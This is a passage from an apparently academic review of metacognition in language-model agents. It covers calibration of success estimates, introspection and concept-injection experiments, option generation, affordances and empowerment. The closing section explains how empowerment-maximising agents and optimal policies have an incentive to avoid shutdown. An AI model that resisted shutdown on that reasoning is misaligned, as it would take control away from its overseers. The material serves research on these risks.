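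Even if a model's activations contain information about its own ability, the model may not use it. Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. In the later layers, just before the reply, the two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the activations, so changing the signal for "needs a tool" would hardly alter the signal for "will call a tool". They treated the first probe's prediction as the model's belief and found that most wrong decisions arose in going from this belief to the choice of whether to call a tool, a problem they call a "knowing-doing gap".

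Their method favours that conclusion because they trained the first probe to match the model's actual needs as closely as possible. This keeps the apparent errors of belief low, so more of the wrong decisions count as failures to act. The perpendicular directions are also consistent with a network that carries information about difficulty but never forms a belief about what it can do. GPT-5's results in KAware are better evidence of a gap between knowing and acting, because the model itself stated that it needed no tool.

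### Predicting success on longer tasks

An agent that takes on an hour of programming, or a trip with six connections, has to estimate how likely a long series of actions is to succeed. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the agent succeeds. For example, it should complete about 70 per cent of the tasks to which it gives a 70 per cent chance. The estimates discriminate if tasks that succeed tend to get higher estimates than tasks that fail, which AUROC measures. If an agent gives every task a 70 per cent chance and succeeds on 70 per cent of them, its estimates are perfectly calibrated but don't help it decide which tasks to decline.

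Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began by asking models to predict their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and better at making this distinction, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

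The researchers then offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, with a dollar for each success and a dollar's penalty for each failure. The model could decline any contract, and saw the results of those it accepted. Since it could solve about half of the tasks, it would earn nothing on average if it accepted every contract, and 50 cents per contract offered if it accepted only those it could solve. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 stayed overconfident and made almost no profit.

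In this game, the models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, but they lost money because those estimates were too high. GPT-5 had the opposite problem in KAware, where its judgement was good but it didn't act on it. The difference may be because a bad contract cost the model a dollar, while KAware's pass rate didn't penalise unnecessary calls. If so, some of the gap between knowing and acting reflects weak incentives and would shrink if developers told agents what each call costs.

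Barkan and colleagues also gave ten models longer tasks that involved fixing real software, and asked for a new estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average, and only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better at the end than after the first call. The researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

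In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on 100 harder software tasks and found larger errors in their estimates of success. One copy of the model did each task, and other copies estimated its chance of success. Copies asked before the work could read the existing code but not run it, while those asked afterwards could also read the proposed fix.

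| Model | Average estimate afterwards | Actual success rate | AUROC beforehand | AUROC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Seeing the finished work seemed to make the model slightly worse at telling successes from failures, although with only 100 tasks the differences aren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible fix distracts the model from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the copy asked beforehand gave a 45 per cent chance of success and identified a technical detail that would be hard to get right. The copy that saw the fix found its logic sound and gave 82 per cent, but the fix failed.

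Estimates made during the work were little better. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58 per cent at the one-quarter point of a task to 17 per cent at the three-quarter point, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on those that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned attempts that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

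Asking the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate reduced overconfidence in all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes by almost the same amount, much as subtracting a constant from every estimate would have. For Claude and Gemini, estimates fell more for bad fixes than for good ones, which suggests that the search was finding real faults, but the sample was too small to be sure.

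Developers can also train agents to make better estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had the small model Qwen2.5-7B state its confidence at each step of household, adventure-game and shopping tasks simulated in text. Training rewarded each estimate according to how the whole attempt turned out:

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and Y is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The agent can't raise its average reward by exaggerating. If its true chance of success is 0.3, saying 0.9 earns 0.43 on average, while saying 0.3 earns 0.79, the highest average possible.

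After training, AUROC on recorded attempts rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. Part of this gain came from attempt length, since longer attempts are more likely to be failing. A formula using only the step number and the length of the model's output matched or beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, the agent's estimates still scored 0.63–0.81, compared with roughly chance before training.

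Another experiment compared the agent's repeated attempts at the same task in a live environment. The trained agent had learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell successful attempts from failing ones at the same task. Such an agent could warn a traveller that it probably can't book a trip with six connections, but might not notice that it had just booked the third connection for the wrong day.

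## Telling introspection from general knowledge

Suppose a traveller asks the booking agent whether it can arrange a trip with six connections, and the agent replies that it would probably get one of them wrong. The reply is true, but the agent may not have learned this from its own case. Its training text may include articles about language-model agents failing at long tasks, and anyone who had read them could have given the same warning. The argument that such a reply is not metacognition has three premises:

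1. Metacognition requires monitoring, so a metacognitive report has to depend on the state or ability it describes.
2. The agent's reply depends only on what it has read about agents in general.
3. The agent would have read the same articles, and given the same reply, even if it were unusually good at long trips.

It follows that the reply doesn't depend on the agent's own ability, so it isn't metacognitive.

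Experiments can test whether the second premise is true of a particular agent, but philosophers dispute the first. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes two families of views. In one, a system knows its own states by forming further states about them. In the other, self-knowledge is closer to a special case of knowledge of the world. Peter Carruthers holds that people work out their own mental states by the same inferences they use on other people. Alex Byrne holds that people find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true. If either is right, a rule that excluded everything learned by looking outward would exclude much of what people know about themselves.

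*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) gives a contrasting example. Someone takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can now correctly report that they have a fever, but this isn't introspection, because anyone else in the room could also read the thermometer. The paper also objects on practical grounds that asking a system about itself has no special benefit if an outsider can learn the same thing by the same method.

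Both sides are partly right about options. The booking agent should look outward, for instance at its tool descriptions, to find out whether it can pay. But it can't learn from a tool description whether it considered messaging the traveller before it paid. It could use general knowledge to give a plausible answer, but not a reliable one.

### Privileged access

A system has privileged access to a fact about itself if it can report that fact more accurately than an equally informed outsider can. Researchers test for this by asking a model M1 and a second model M2 the same questions about M1 and checking whether M1 does better. Making M2 "equally informed" is hard, because M2 may know too little about M1's past behaviour or be too different from M1 to make good use of what it knows. Song, Lederman and colleagues also require M1's method to be more reliable than any method an outsider could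 use with the same amount of computation or less.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) dealt with the first difficulty by training the outsider on M1's behaviour. Their questions ask a model about an answer it would give, such as the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If it would continue with "Fuji", the correct answer is "u". The model has to reply without first writing the continuation or any reasoning. The researchers then run it on the original text to see how it actually continues.

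One study trained Llama 70B on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new tasks, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. When the roles were reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4 per cent accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6 per cent. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama hardly improved with more than 10,000 examples.

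Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

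One suggested explanation is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes the answer it would give and then works out the requested property of that answer. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, as when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of the main character in a story. Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour also disappeared when the question was whether it would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this with 74.5 per cent accuracy and GPT-4o with 76.5 per cent.

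After training, the models' predictions also reflected how likely their second and third most likely answers were, so a self-simulation may include more than the top answer. But these are answers the model might give on another run, not actions it compared and rejected. An outsider can also find them by running the model many times, but that would not reveal what the model considered on any one run.

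### The outsider as a near-copy

Llama may have beaten GPT-4o only because the two models are so different. A model more like Llama might have predicted Llama just as well. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. They compared two measures of which of two sentences a model prefers. The direct measure comes from the probabilities the model gives to the sentences:

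ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The other measure, ΔMeta, comes from the model's answer when asked which sentence is better English. If a model can introspect on its probabilities, its answers should match its own ΔDirect better than a very similar model's ΔDirect.

The more similar two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity alone would predict. The same was true when the models had to choose the better next word, even in strings of random words, which had no correct answer.

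This test is demanding because even if a model did consult its own probabilities, its answers would also fit a near-copy with almost the same probabilities. The lack of an advantage over near-copies therefore doesn't rule out internal access. A stronger reason for doubt is that, in the grammar experiment, the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25, so there was little self-knowledge of any kind to explain.

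The two studies may be compatible, because Song, Mahowald and Hu tested models without extra training, and the models in *Looking Inward* were also poor at predicting themselves before training. GPT-4o was initially right 32.6 per cent of the time, only slightly better than always guessing the most common answer.

Song, Lederman and colleagues got another negative result when they asked four GPT and Gemini models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its temperature was high or low. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than that of other models. However, software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities,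 so the network may have had no internal state that reflected the setting. The experiment shows clearly how general knowledge can pass for self-knowledge, but it is weak evidence about whether models can introspect on the internal states they do have.

### Tests modelled on animal research

Animals can't describe their thoughts, so psychologists test whether they act on them, for instance by letting an animal skip a trial when it is unsure. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this approach because a model's fluent self-descriptions may simply come from its training text.

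In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer each question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can tell what it knows should pass to its teammate the questions it would get wrong. Before the game, Ackerman recorded which questions each model got right. He then measured how well this predicted the model's decisions to answer, after controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as the question's topic and length. Many models showed a significant relationship, but the correlation never exceeded 0.3 (where 1 is perfect) across 17 models and four sets of questions.

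To account for general knowledge, Ackerman also obtained, for some models, an estimate of how many college-educated people would know each answer. Together with the visible signs of difficulty, this estimate often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own record did. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet delegated well enough for the team to score higher than its better member did alone, by 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another.

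The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the answer it would give and use that information. The model sees a multiple-choice question that it answered earlier, but not its answer. The prompt tells it that the answer was wrong, whether or not this is true, and asks for a different one. To obey reliably, the model has to know what it would have said. Since any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman also ran a neutral version in which the prompt says that the first answer was lost. The score is

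lift = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the share of answers that change in the game and c₀ is the share that change in the neutral version. A model that always avoided its earlier answer would score 1.

Many models scored above zero, but some could have done so by picking an implausible answer or by choosing more randomly. Only GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4.1 passed the checks against these strategies on both sets of multiple-choice questions. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have.

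When a model changed its answer, it tended to choose the one it had originally ranked second. In Ackerman's interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, four models did this in 43.5 to 73.1 per cent of cases, compared with a third for a random choice among the other three answers. So the second-ranked answer was still available to the model. But a network could produce the same result by suppressing its strongest answer and giving the next strongest, without representing either as "the answer I would give" or "the one I rejected".

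### Concepts placed in a model's activations

The experiments described so far infer a model's inner state from its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead put a known state into the model and asked about it. Lindsey recorded Claude's activations in response to "Tell me about bread", subtracted its average activations for other words, and treated the difference as a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject a thought into its network, and asked whether it noticed one and what the thought was about. On some trials, Lindsey added the pattern to the activations while the model processed the question and replied.

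A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word for it, and then named it correctly. This excluded cases where the model could have worked out the answer by reading its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the best settings, and the production models never reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions.

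Failures were more common. In one, the model responded to an injection of "ocean" by saying, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to an agent's choices. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations before the word appeared, the model tended to say it had meant to write it. This suggests that its answer drew on its earlier activations as well as the text. An agent might use the same ability to tell whether it had intended a tool call, though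 the experiment covers only an action that had already taken place.

### Replications and failures in 2026

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9 per cent of coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9 per cent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. The injections also made Qwen more willing to accept absurd claims. With one setting, it said in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

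Singh and colleagues asked whether the models detect injections or only that something is odd. They added trials with no injection, in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, but they often classified these trials as injections too. When the researchers added "text manipulation" as a possible answer, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection.

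Singh and colleagues argue that even perfect detection wouldn't be enough for introspection in the strong sense, because a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold. They require a second-order representation, which is a representation of another of the model's representations. Lindsey has a similar requirement and acknowledges that the experiments provide only indirect evidence that it is met. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) is more favourable to introspection, arguing that detecting an anomaly can be the first stage of a metacognitive process and reporting evidence against a direct link from the injection to the answer.

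Detection also depends heavily on the prompt and on training. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), adding a document about introspection in language models to the prompt reduced Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent but helped Qwen-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which a small amount of extra training let models detect up to 95.5 per cent of injections and name 71.2 per cent of new concepts. The training could have brought out an existing ability or built a detector for this one task.

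The clearest failure is in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026). The experimenters injected a pattern for pain into the models. It changed their behaviour, and a probe could still detect it where the answer formed. The models could also be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, they reported it no more often than in matched control trials, apart from one difference of 2.2 percentage points. A model can therefore fail to report a state that affects its behaviour and is available for it to report.

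### Reporting a rejected option

These experiments test knowledge of quite different things.

| Experiment | What the model has to know | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Binder and colleagues | The answer it would give | Its behaviour, perhaps by way of an inner state |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Which sentence or word it finds more probable | An inner state |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Its temperature | A setting outside the network |
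| Ackerman, Delegate Game | Whether it knows the answer | Its knowledge of facts |
| Ackerman, Second Chance Game | The answer it would have given | An inner state, with the possible answers listed in the prompt |
| Lindsey and the replications | Whether its activations contain an added concept, and which one | An inner state |

None of them asks a model what else it could have done or which alternatives it considered. The Second Chance Game comes closest, but the prompt supplies the alternatives and the model never has to report one.

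Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, looked for rejected alternatives in a model's activations instead of asking the model about them. The model chose between routes in simple worlds described in text, and Sion used a probe to identify an unchosen route from the activations just before the model answered. The first probe scored 2.0 per cent on 293 pairs of cases, compared with 19.5 per cent for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion then noticed that a probe could succeed by identifying the chosen route and eliminating it. To prevent this, a new design used pairs of worlds in which the model made the same choice but a different one of the two remaining routes led onwards. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not significantly better than guessing. Sion doesn't conclude from this that the model represented no alternatives.

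To test whether an agent knows what it rejected, researchers would have to combine this kind of measurement with the agent's own report. Suppose they give the booking agent the two Lisbon fares, turn off its written reasoning, and collect runs in which it pays for the Wednesday flight. The main alternatives are messaging the traveller and searching from another airport. The researchers would use probes to look for each alternative in the activations before the payment call, and the patching test adapted from Cruz's chess experiment to check whether that alternative affected the agent's choice.

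After the payment call, the researchers would ask which other action the agent had considered, giving it both alternatives and "neither" as options in random order. They shouldn't ask earlier, because the question could make the agent consider the alternatives. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) includes a harder condition, in which a model has to volunteer that something was unusual. Similarly, the researchers could ask the agent to explain the booking and see whether it mentions the right alternative.

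To rule out general knowledge, the researchers could create pairs of runs with identical text. They would slightly strengthen the representation of messaging in one run and of searching in the other, keeping only pairs in which the agent still pays. The correct report would differ between the two runs. An outsider who sees only the text can't distinguish them, and so can't be right more than half the time on average. An agent that did reliably better would have privileged access to the alternative it rejected. The researchers would have to stop strengthening the representation before asking the question, because otherwise it might push the corresponding word directly into the answer.

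They would also need runs without steering, because an option strengthened by steering may not resemble one that the agent considers by itself. The outsider here would be a second model that had learned from many earlier runs to predict which alternative the probes would find. A further control, based on the one Singh and colleagues used, would be to mention another airport in an email. If the agent then reported considering that airport, but its activations showed no sign of this, its report would be based on its input rather than its own state.

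If the agent failed, the researchers could train a copy to name the alternative. A copy that learned to do this on new runs would show that the information was available and the original agent hadn't reported it. If the agent succeeded, Singh and colleagues could still object that a direct link from the activations to the answer might explain the result. This objection matters for deciding whether to call the ability metacognition, but it matters less to a traveller who only needs an accurate report of whether the agent considered asking before it spent 210 euros.

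## Which options come to mind, and wanting more or fewer of them

An agent can't reject an option that never came to mind. If the booking agent never thinks of messaging the traveller, a probe of its activations won't find that option, and an honest answer about what else it considered won't mention it. An agent can also consider each option without considering the set as a whole. It could judge both Lisbon fares correctly without noticing that two flights are very few to choose from.

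### The set of moves as an object

The cramped chess position that McCarthy described is a case where it helps to judge the set of moves as a whole. Suppose two positions each have 30 legal moves and the same score for the best move, but 20 moves are safe in the first position and only two in the second. A program that keeps just the highest score will rate the positions as equal, while a human player will call the second one cramped. The human's judgement is useful because scores can be wrong. If the best move has a flaw, the first player has 19 safe moves left and the second has one. A program that could search to the end of the game wouldn't need the idea of a cramped position, but one with little time to search might.

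McCarthy also listed thoughts about choices that a robot should be able to represent. One, about past options, is that it could have got a cheap fare by making a reservation yesterday. Another, about future options, is that it can apply to any university next year and so doesn't need to decide now.

To address a shortage of options, an agent needs a standard for how much choice is enough and a belief about why it has so little. Suppose a booking agent finds only two flights, one over budget and the other requiring a hotel stay. If it works out that it searched too late, when most seats had gone, it can search earlier before the next trip.

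### How people narrow the field

Most situations don't come with a complete list of options, as the rules of chess provide for moves, so an agent considers only the options it has come up with.

People consider a tiny fraction of the things they could do. In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research from across the cognitive sciences and found that the actions people consider by default are both likely to occur and generally valuable. They propose that this bias appears in many kinds of thinking, and that its main function is probably to help with decisions. In a commentary with the same title, Flores-Kanter (2020) argues that their model should include emotion as well as probability and value.

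If Phillips and colleagues are right, people will tend to miss actions that are rarely useful but happen to be right for the situation. A human assistant given the two Lisbon fares would soon think of paying for one of them, but might not think of asking the hosts to start the meeting at 4 p.m. so that the traveller could take a later, cheaper flight.

*Decision making under uncertain categorization* describes an experiment by Gettys and colleagues in which undergraduates working alone thought of only about half of the useful actions for a realistic problem.

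Failing to think of an action is different from ruling it out. McCarthy noted that people often rule out actions with obviously bad consequences and treat the rest as the things they can do. Someone reminded of an action they ruled out may reply that they could do it but "really can't", and give a reason. They have no such reason to give if they had overlooked the action, though they may invent one.

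### Affordances in reinforcement learning

Most reinforcement learning algorithms assume that every action is available in every state. In *What can I do here?* (2020), Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues developed a theory of agents that first narrow the list of actions to consider. They took the word "affordance" from the psychologist James Gibson, who used it for the actions an environment makes possible for a particular creature. Water, for example, affords swimming to a fish but not to a land animal.

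To define an affordance, they first define what it means for an action to succeed. Each action a has an intent, written Iₐ(s), which is the distribution of next states that the action should produce from state s. The environment's actual distribution is P(·|s, a). The agent has the affordance if the two are close enough:

d(Iₐ(s), P(·|s, a)) ≤ ε

Here ε is a tolerance between 0 and 1, and d is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcome in common. Suppose a robot on a grid intends to move one cell to the left. If the move works 80 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it is, the distance is 0.2, so the robot has the affordance at any tolerance of 0.2 or more. If a wall blocks the move, the robot never moves and the distance is 1, so it lacks the affordance at any tolerance below 1.

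An action can meet this definition and still be a bad idea. Someone who is about to go to bed can still use a coffee machine to make coffee. The filter therefore removes actions that won't work, and the agent then judges which of the others are worth taking.

Filtering made planning much faster on large grids, and its effect on the quality of the plans depended on how much data the agent had. Khetarpal and colleagues had an agent learn the effects of its actions on a 19 × 19 grid from recorded sequences of random moves. With only 25 to 200 sequences, the agent planned best when it kept an intermediate number of actions, because keeping too few lost good routes and keeping too many led it to rely on actions whose effects it had estimated badly. With more data, larger sets worked better. An agent may therefore do well to ignore options it doesn't understand and reconsider them as it learns.

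The agent can also learn the filter. In another experiment, Khetarpal and colleagues trained a small network to predict which intents an action would achieve from each position in a box divided by a wall. They then tested moves longer than any in the training data. An ordinary model of the environment predicted that the agent could pass through the wall, while the network correctly ruled this out.

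However, the researchers had to supply the intents, and the planner treats everything outside the filtered set as impossible. If nobody specifies an intent for an action, the agent cannot discover that the action is useful.

### A language model as the filter

A language model might supply some of this missing knowledge. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, tested the idea on a simulated robot arm that had to move coloured blocks close together. The arm chose among ready-made skills, such as picking up the orange block and placing it somewhere. (Reinforcement learning researchers call such multi-step skills "options", a different sense of the word from the one used here.)

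The language model read a description of the table and listed the skills that would work. Its instructions included rules, for example that the arm can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. The model then predicted the result of each listed skill, and a search program used these predictions to look for a successful sequence. For comparison, the researchers also ran the search with predictions for any skill, and with a correct list produced by ordinary code. The results table covers three blocks, averaged over four runs.

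| Skills the search considered | Simulations needed | Language-model calls | Steps to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | More than 4 (never succeeded) | 40 | More than 10 |
| Those the language model listed | 2.75 | 43.25 | 5 |
| Those on the correct list | 2.5 | 15.75 | 2 |

The language model's list turned failure into success, but it didn't reduce the number of calls, and the arm took more than twice as many steps as it did with the correct list. For five blocks, the average reward in the test environment was 1.56 with the filter and 0.79 without it. For seven blocks, it was 0.21 with the filter and −0.84 without it, but the filtered results varied widely between runs.

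An inaccurate list of skills can hurt an agent's performance more than having no list. When the researchers replaced the language model's predictions with a perfect simulator but made the list less accurate, performance collapsed. Predicting the outcomes of the listed actions perfectly helps little if the necessary action isn't listed.

Considering fewer actions can speed up an agent's search, but it can also make success impossible. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions, and only one sequence of five will solve its task. If it tries sequences at random, it needs 20⁵ = 3.2 million attempts on average. If it considers only four actions, and all the necessary ones are among them, the average falls to 4⁵ = 1,024. If a necessary action is missing from the four, the agent will never succeed.

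Khetarpal and colleagues address this by reserving a small probability for actions outside the list. In the example, the agent could choose from its four listed actions 80 per cent of the time and from the other 16 the remaining 20 per cent.

| How the agent chooses each action | Average attempts if all five steps are on the list | Average attempts if one step is not |
|---|---|---|
| Only from the list | 1,024 | Never succeeds |
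| From the list 80% of the time | 3,125 | 50,000 |
| From all 20 equally | 3.2 million | 3.2 million |

The best amount to reserve depends on the task, which the agent doesn't know in advance. An adaptive method provably needs at most e(2L + 3) times as many attempts as the best fixed amount for each task, where L is the length of the sequence. For a five-step sequence, that limit is about 35 times as many.

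This protects an agent against wrongly leaving out an action it could name, but it requires a complete list of actions to draw from. The booking agent has no such list. It could write any email to anyone, and choosing emails at random would almost never produce a sensible request to move the meeting.

### Suspecting that an option is missing

An agent can have evidence that it has overlooked an option without knowing what the option is. If the traveller mentions that a colleague flew to Lisbon the same morning for 150 euros, the agent knows that its two fares weren't the only ones available. Similarly, a reader of McCarthy's newspaper chess problem who knows that there is a checkmate in three, but hasn't found it, knows that the search is incomplete.

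A flaw shared by all the known options is a weaker clue. Both Lisbon flights cause trouble because the agent has treated the 2 p.m. meeting as fixed. If it asked which assumption the options share, it might think of moving the meeting.

The agent could also estimate how many options it has missed by making two lists separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and fishing again. Suppose each list has six options and four appear on both. The second list then contains two thirds of the options on the first. If it also contains two thirds of all options, there are nine in total. The two lists contain eight different options, so about one is missing. This method assumes the lists are independent, but two runs of the same language model will tend to miss the same unusual actions, which makes the estimate too low. Lists from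 different models, or from a model and a person, should work better.

Researchers could adapt the experiment by Gettys and colleagues to directly test the range of options a language model generates. Experts would compile the useful actions for a realistic problem, and the researchers would count how many the model found. They should keep separate counts of the actions it lists on request and those it considers while doing the task, since a request for alternatives may prompt a search the model wouldn't otherwise make.

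The block experiment is only indirect evidence because it measured the arm's performance, not which skills the language model left out. The OptionWorld test of personal assistants counted failures to take or adjust an available action, but didn't distinguish agents that overlooked the action from agents that thought of it and decided against it.

### Ranking situations by freedom

An agent that wants more options has to be able to tell which situations offer more. McCarthy proposed an ordering in which situation s₁ is at least as free as s₂ if every condition that a single action can bring about from s₂ is also achievable by a single action from s₁:

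s₁ ≥ s₂ if {conditions achievable from s₂} ⊆ {conditions achievable from s₁}

For example, someone who drives to work can shop on the way home, which may be impractical for someone who cycles. If driving also allows everything that cycling does, the driver is at least as free as the cyclist.

The ordering can't rank every pair of situations. Suppose the company allows 300 euros for the whole Lisbon trip, and a hotel room costs 80. The Wednesday flight costs 210 euros, or 250 with a flexible ticket. With the ordinary ticket, the agent has 90 euros left, so it can book the room but can't get a refund on the flight. With the flexible ticket, it can get a refund but has only 50 euros left, which isn't enough for the room. Each ticket leaves the agent an option that the other doesn't, so neither situation is at least as free as the other.

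If the flexible ticket cost 210 euros too, it would seem to leave the agent with more freedom. But even this depends on which conditions we choose to count. If "the agent holds an ordinary ticket" is one of them, only buying the ordinary ticket makes it achievable, so the two situations again can't be ranked. McCarthy acknowledged that this part of his theory was less developed than the rest.

### Empowerment

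If a measure gives every situation a number, any two situations can be compared. *Empowerment*, a 2005 paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, starts from the finding that players of the board game Othello do better on average when they have more moves available. But counting actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result, as when you turn a page with your left hand or your right.

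They therefore measure how much influence an agent's actions have on what it later senses. Empowerment is

E = max I(A; S)

where A is the agent's sequence of actions over a chosen number of steps, and S is what it senses at the end. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average amount that S reveals about A, measured in bits. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could distribute its choices. It measures what the agent could do, whatever it is likely to do.

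If actions have no random effects, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach and tell apart. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin and colleagues use a grid on which an agent can move in four directions or stay put. Moving into a wall has the same result as staying put, so the agent's empowerment over one step depends on the walls, even though it always has five actions.

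| Agent's position | Cells it can be in after one step | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| In a dead end | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |

Objects that the agent can control also add to its empowerment. Over five steps on an open grid, empowerment is 5.93 bits. It rises as high as 7.79 bits near a box that the agent can push, because the agent can then bring about different combinations of its own position and the box's. If the agent can't sense the box, the increase disappears. Similarly, if a booking agent's payment tool returned "OK" whether or not the card worked, the difference between those two results would add nothing to the agent's empowerment.

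Empowerment gives every distinguishable outcome equal weight. Ten flights to cities the traveller has no reason to visit would therefore increase empowerment more than one suitable flight to Lisbon. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, accept that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a goal if reaching it leaves few options. Klyubin and colleagues qualify their summary of the principle with "everything else being equal".

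The usual calculation also assumes that the agent chooses all its actions in advance, which resembles the stricter of McCarthy and Hayes's two definitions of "can". *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a closed-loop version, in which later actions can depend on what has happened so far. It also counts the whole course of events, not just the final state.

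### Options and power

An AI system that tries to keep its options open can be dangerous, because being switched off removes all of them. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating every action of a dead agent as having the same effect, which makes its empowerment zero. An agent that maximised empowerment would therefore have a direct reason to avoid being switched off.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that agents with ordinary goals can have a similar incentive, even if they place no value on options for their own sake. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

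POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function, which stands for a goal, and E is the average over many such functions. V* is the total reward the best policy for R would collect starting from s, with later rewards discounted at rate γ. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can't control the reward for its current state. The factor in front keeps the result on the scale of a single reward.

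Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever gets 1/2 on average, so that state's POWER is 1/2. If the agent can choose between two states and stay in the one it picks, it gets the higher of two random numbers, which averages 2/3.

The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose an agent is at a fork where going left leads to shutdown, and going right leads to a choice of two final states in which it keeps running. There are six ways to assign the long-run rewards 0, 1 and 2 to the three final states. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of them, and going right is optimal in the other four. Whenever a set of rewards favours going left, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state on the right produces a set that favours going right. Turner and colleagues prove that similar reasoning applies wherever one choice leads to a larger set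 of outcomes than another, and the larger set contains a copy of the smaller. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour staying alive, although most of them look nothing like the game's usual score.

"Most" here means most ways of rearranging the rewards, with each counted equally. Developers, however, choose goals deliberately, and the paper acknowledges that they usually try to specify good ones. A developer could give an agent a goal for which shutting down is best, and the theorem doesn't show how hard that would be.

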